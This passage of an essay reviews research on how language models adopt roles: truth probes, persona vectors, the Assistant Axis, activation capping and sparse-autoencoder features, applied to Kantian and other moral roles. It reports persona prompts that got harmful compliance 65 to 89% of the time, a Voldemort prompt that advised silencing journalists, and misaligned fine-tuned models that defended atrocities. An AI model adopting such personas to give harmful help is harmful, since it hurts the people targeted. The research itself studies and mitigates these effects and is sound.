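A Kantian's commitments are mostly moral principles rather than simple factual claims. A probe trained on simple facts finds a direction that separates true factual claims from false ones, but that direction may not separate the moral principles a model accepts from those it rejects.

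The tests of emergent misalignment included some moral statements. In the betrayal category, "You should break promises to friends when it is inconvenient" counts as false and the opposite as true. After training on bad medical advice, the lift for the false statements in this category was 0.13 in Llama and 0.07 in Qwen 2.5 14B, but −0.07 in Qwen 3 8B. Llama's lift was 0.12 for cynical statements about kindness, which the study uses as a control, and only 0.03 for statements endorsing violence. Yet the models defended their claims at high rates in every category. For moral claims at least, a model's conduct in conversation can change a good deal while the truth probe's readings change little.

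Labeling moral claims as true or false is also a problem. Everyone now agrees about the ether, but moral traditions still disagree about cases such as breaking an inconvenient promise, which an act utilitarian would do if it produced more welfare. A moral version of the experiment would need a basis for comparison other than agreed truth. Researchers could take verdicts that the default assistant rejects, half of which a Kantian would accept, and test whether a Kantian role affects the two halves differently. This would test the role's influence without requiring them to decide which verdicts are true.

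Evidence about values also complicates the ranking of methods, in which prompting is rated as shallow. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to turn GPT-4.1 into the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with biographical examples refused to help, while the version made with a two-sentence system prompt recommended turning the public against them. The prompt did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity. A prompt can therefore change value-laden answers substantially, at least in a model that accepts such roles readily. But the measure of changed values mostly counts harmful answers, so it would hardly detect a switch from Kant to Mill.

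None of this settles whether a role can govern a model's inferences, because an actor can reason correctly from premises he doesn't believe, as Raz's meat-eater does. Of these measures, the truth probe comes closest to measuring belief. Defence under challenge shows whether the model maintains a claim under social pressure, but a good reasoner might abandon a premise after hearing that experts reject it. Downstream use tests inference most directly, because the model has to derive an answer it wasn't given from the claim.

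By that measure, the models fine-tuned to play historical figures did badly. In about two-thirds of the tests, the model asserted something in character and then didn't reason from it. For role-play, this is a worse failure than disbelief, because an actor who knows there is no ether should still be able to say that, for Darwin, starlight couldn't cross a space without it. Open Character Training doubled the rate at which models reasoned from their assertions, to 70%, while the probe's reading moved only about an eighth of the way from false to true, so the models could use a premise without representing it as fully true.

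Other experiments had similar results. Slocum and colleagues found that models given a false fact in a prompt also used it in their later reasoning. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model fine-tuned on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim. The model acted on the claim only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. It had learned what a character believes and could act accordingly.

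The blog post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. This is a serious problem for a test of belief, but much less so for a test of inference, where the tester hopes to find competent role-play. The post suggests that harmful beliefs might work slightly better for testing belief, because a model may refuse to play along with them. For example, a model that has learned that uranium is lighter than air could be asked whether one can safely jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. By this reasoning, the misaligned models' defence of atrocities is somewhat better evidence of belief than anything a model playing Darwin says about the ether, though the training may just have made the misaligned models less likely to refuse.

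Downstream use is still a rough measure of inference. The judge checks only whether the later answer fits the earlier claim, not the steps between them, so a model could pass by rewording the claim. The researchers have also just given the model the relevant premise, whereas in the diary case it would have to find the premise itself.

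## What remains of the default assistant when a model takes a role

A model that takes on a role may carry the Assistant's traits and preferences into it, along with the Assistant's factual knowledge. This could help explain why the model's default values so often persist in its behaviour.

Research on this question builds on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Chen and colleagues (2025) made them by prompting a model first to show a trait and then to suppress it, and comparing the hidden states (described in Beckmann and Butlin, *Where is the Mind?*, 2026). They covered seven traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour. Adding the "evil" vector made a model misbehave, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Marks and colleagues note that this vector breaks down into narrower parts, such as insults, conspiracy theories and psychological manipulation, so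 one label can cover several different things.

### A direction for being the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from analysts to ghosts. For each character, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers. A judge model screened out answers that ignored the role, and the researchers averaged the hidden states over the remaining answers to get a vector for the character.

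Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Four to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default Assistant was very near the end with the consultants. They defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average hidden state minus the average for the characters that the model fully played, which gives a direction similar to the main one.

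Shifting a model's hidden states along this axis changes how fully it takes on a role. When researchers asked Qwen, in the role of an economist, where it came from, it normally replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. When they shifted its hidden states away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Larger shifts often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Moving a model towards the Assistant can also change the content of its answers. Lu and colleagues tested prompts that assign a character who would agree to harmful requests. These prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, but much less often after a shift towards the Assistant. The shifted model still engaged with the question in most cases. As an eco-extremist, Llama normally recommended vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses, but after the shift it recommended boycotts and reports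 to regulators. The Assistant's preferences can evidently replace a character's, though the experiment forced the shift and doesn't show how often this happens in an ordinary role.

A gentler method, activation capping, intervenes only when a model strays too far from the Assistant. If v is the axis scaled to length 1, h is the hidden state and τ is the minimum allowed position, the new state is

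h′ = h + max(0, τ − v · h) v

With τ = 5, the cap raises a state at 3 to 5 and leaves a state at 7 unchanged. Applying the cap to several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Qwen still accepted roles under the cap but refused harmful requests or steered them towards legal alternatives.

The axis measures how far a model is from the Assistant, but not which character it has taken on. Angels and demons are about equally far away, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing a demon. Similarly, a Kantian role and a utilitarian one could have the same position on the axis and lead to opposite verdicts. The characters are broad types, not adherents of particular moral theories. In Gemma and Llama, a zealot is among the characters least similar to the Assistant. This may mean that moral commitment moves a model away from its default,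 but a zealot also differs from a consultant in tone.

Lu and colleagues offer a slightly stronger hint about religion. They steered base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models described more supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and significantly fewer spiritual or religious purposes. A model may therefore have to move further from its default to take a religious role than a secular one.

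### Conversations that pull a model back

Lu and colleagues also used three other models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious. The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77). Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the model near the Assistant end.

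Requests for explanations can also undo a role. In one conversation, Qwen started in the role of a broker of insider information and gave unethical advice. After the user asked for enough explanations, it returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Tests of moral reasoning usually ask for a verdict and an explanation, so they may pull a model out of the Kantian role they are meant to measure, though nobody has checked this for moral roles.

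Two later studies suggest that a model may not have one stable Assistant. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models and found drift in long coding sessions, although coding had kept Lu and colleagues' models close to the Assistant in shorter conversations. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Two separate English extractions had a cosine similarity of 0.97, while the similarity to English was 0.91 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese and 0.38 for Swahili. A tester who compares a model's answers on Islamic law in Arabic and English may therefore be comparing two somewhat different defaults as well as two languages.

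### Splitting the Assistant into features

The axis reduces being the Assistant to a single number. A sparse autoencoder gives more detail. It is a separate network that learns to approximate a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ is its strength in this hidden state. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. A feature is a direction together with its strength, and researchers hope that each feature has a meaning people can recognize, such as text about dogs.

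Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, applied this method to Gemma-3-4B, a small model with 34 layers. They compared three settings:

- **Default assistant:** the model replies to a user who expresses an emotion, such as relief about a broken suitcase.
- **Assigned role:** the model replies to similar messages as a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy.
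- **Story writing:** the model writes a story in which a character expresses an emotion.

The researchers recorded the features at the boundary between the user's message and the answer, and at the words "you" and "I". They discarded features that were rare, equally common in all settings or dependent on the exact prompt. They then strengthened and suppressed each remaining feature on 12 new prompts. A judge model described what changed, and the researchers labeled the feature. They kept only features with a consistent effect, which left 108 at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22.

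| Features | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring back the Assistant, its traits or its identity | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Set a tone, such as formal or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Introduce a topic, such as teaching or machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Present in the Assistant and all four roles | 24 | 20 | 9 |

The last row overlaps with the others. Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a speaker if its average activity for that speaker was at least half its highest average for any of the five speakers.

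Of the 15 features in the top row, 11 concern the Assistant's traits or identity. They make a character comfort the user, offer help, ask whether the user has questions or mention being an AI. According to *The Assistant in Disguise*, a blog post by one of the researchers, these features were active on average in 83% of default answers, 51% of answers in a role and 2% of stories. A similar set in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 74%, 56% and almost zero. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role keeps a core of the Assistant and adds to it, while a character in a story lacks that core.

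The design may make this core look larger than it is. The most persistent feature, which leads the model to validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of the answers from the Assistant and from every role, including the dog. But every user message in these settings expressed an emotion, and a kind teacher or a friendly dog would respond to that as part of the role. The feature was absent from the stories, which had no distressed user to comfort. The core might be much smaller if measured on questions about promises or inheritance.

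### What the role adds

The features that distinguish the roles mostly appear in the later layers. At layer 9, the robot has a "technology" feature and Poppy has a "dog" feature, but little else distinguishes the roles. By layer 17, Jamy has "hard work" and "gritty", Jane has "teacher" and "friendly", and Poppy has "young child" and "childlike". Most of these features also affect the default Assistant when the researchers strengthen them, so they aren't exclusive to one role.

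Tone and topic are matters of vocabulary, and a model could have all of these features without ever reasoning as its character would. But the study could hardly have found features that affect reasoning, because its test prompts asked speakers to introduce themselves, play a part or tell a story, and never to judge a new case. A feature that helped a model apply a principle would have had no visible effect.

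Danilov and colleagues also found two features at layer 9 that seem to control how immersed the model is in a character. One was active in 4% of the default answers, 45% of Jane's and at least 97.5% of those from the other three roles. Without intervention, the model's answer as an elven archivist called Lyra describes her adjusting her spectacles amid the scent of old parchment. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the answer began "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra". They compare this to the Assistant trying to portray a character.

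Immersion in this sense differs from reasoning from inside a tradition. Jane is the least immersed role and also the most like the Assistant in tone and topic. A Kantian who explains a verdict calmly would probably be closer to Jane than to Poppy. Low immersion would then reflect how such a person talks and wouldn't show that the Kantian reasoning was fake.

### An outside observer or shared machinery

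The persistence of the Assistant's features supports two different views of a moral role. On one view, the Assistant is still speaking. It describes what a Kantian would say, much as a tour guide describes a religion, and the verdict may be its own. Two findings fit this view. The AI-identity feature was active in 47 to 99% of answers, depending on the role, and Qwen still said it came from Alibaba when playing an economist.

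This view doesn't imply surface imitation, though, since Raz's Catholic expert in rabbinical law also speaks from outside the tradition without merely imitating it. The argument from a persisting core also requires that the Assistant's own values settle the verdict, which counting active features can't establish.

On the other view, the model uses the same machinery in every role to understand a case, compare options and draw conclusions, and the role only changes the premises. A Kantian and a utilitarian would then share most of their features, just as two people who disagree about ethics both use ordinary logic. Xu and Sun found a large shared part in their Kantian and utilitarian vectors, which fits this view, but the shared part could also reflect a general request to apply some framework.

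The best evidence that a model uses shared machinery with and without a role comes from its preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a linear probe on Gemma-3-27B's hidden states to predict which tasks the model prefers when it has no role. When they applied the probe to the model playing an evil character, its predictions correlated positively with the character's own preferences (r = 0.24), even though those preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (r = −0.15). This result would be unexpected if the probe detected only what the Assistant likes.

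That correlation is weak, but steering had a much larger effect. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the text of one task and subtracted it from the other. Across six roles, this raised the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%. Gemma apparently represents "this is the better option" similarly across roles, while the role changes which option that is.

Beckmann and Butlin, who also worked on the preference study, interpret its result as evidence that a model does not form its own judgment and then filter it through a character. They suggest that personas largely share the same circuitry. The result may not hold for larger models. The same kind of steering failed in Qwen-3.5-122B, and the probe didn't transfer between that model's default Assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Choosing between tasks also requires much less reasoning than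 deriving a verdict from Kantian premises.

The features that Danilov and colleagues found can't be the general competence that this view describes. Offers of help and reminders of being an AI are manners and self-descriptions. The study's selection method also scored how evenly each feature was spread across the Assistant, the four roles and the stories, on a scale from 0 to 1, and discarded any that scored above 0.95. A feature that any speaker needs in order to reason would score close to 1 and be discarded. One that was equally common in the Assistant and all four roles but never appeared in a story would score log 5 / log 6, or about 0.90, and be kept. So the study found features that separate conversation from fiction, and probably discarded most of those that all reasoning shares.

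### Removing the shared features

An intervention could separate these views. Researchers would suppress the Assistant's features while a model played a Kantian or a jurist, then test it on cases it had never seen. The results should differ depending on what the features do:

| What the features do | Expected result in the role | Expected result without a role |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the Assistant's own judgment | Verdicts move towards the tradition where it conflicts with the default | The default moral leanings weaken |
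| Provide general reasoning ability | More mistakes of every kind | More mistakes of every kind |
| Provide only manners | Same verdicts, fewer offers of help | Same verdicts, fewer offers of help |

The last row seems most likely to apply to the 11 features, given what they do when strengthened. A test of general competence would need to include the evenly spread features that the study discarded.

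Islamic inheritance cases would suit this experiment because different causes should produce different mistakes. If the Assistant's sense of fairness interferes with the role, a model should sometimes give sons and daughters equal shares, and suppressing the right features should make that mistake rarer. If the features provide general competence, suppressing them should also produce wrong denominators and missing heirs. The model must be able to solve such cases to begin with, and one as small as Gemma-3-4B may not be. Activation capping could test the opposite change by keeping a model that is playing a jurist close to the Assistant. If equal shares then became more common, that would show that the default can override the law.

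Suppressing one feature at a time wouldn't be enough. Danilov and colleagues tried removing single features and rarely saw a change, even in behaviour they knew the feature could affect. A sparse autoencoder often splits one concept across several features, and a model can recover the missing information from other tokens. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate the second problem with Qwen 3 32B, which had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine" during a long conversation. When they edited only the information the model had stored from its own earlier answers, moving it towards the Assistant, the model called itself a language model all ten times it was asked who it was. An experimenter therefore has to suppress whole groups of features, at earlier tokens as well as the current one.

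The experiment also needs a control group of equally active features chosen at random, because a strong enough push in almost any direction has some effect. Danilov and colleagues tried 50 random directions at layer 9, and 36 had effects consistent enough to pass their test. None brought back the Assistant, which supports the Assistant label, but most had no clear meaning.

Even a well-supported label describes only what happened in the situations the researchers tested. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for general sceptic and judge roles could reduce sycophancy, although nobody had built them for that purpose. If researchers found a feature that was active only in Kantian roles and filled the answers with talk of duty, they might reasonably call it "Kantian". They would still have to suppress it in the diary case and check whether the model stopped concluding that the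 colleague's lie released the guard from his promise, or reached the same verdict in different words.
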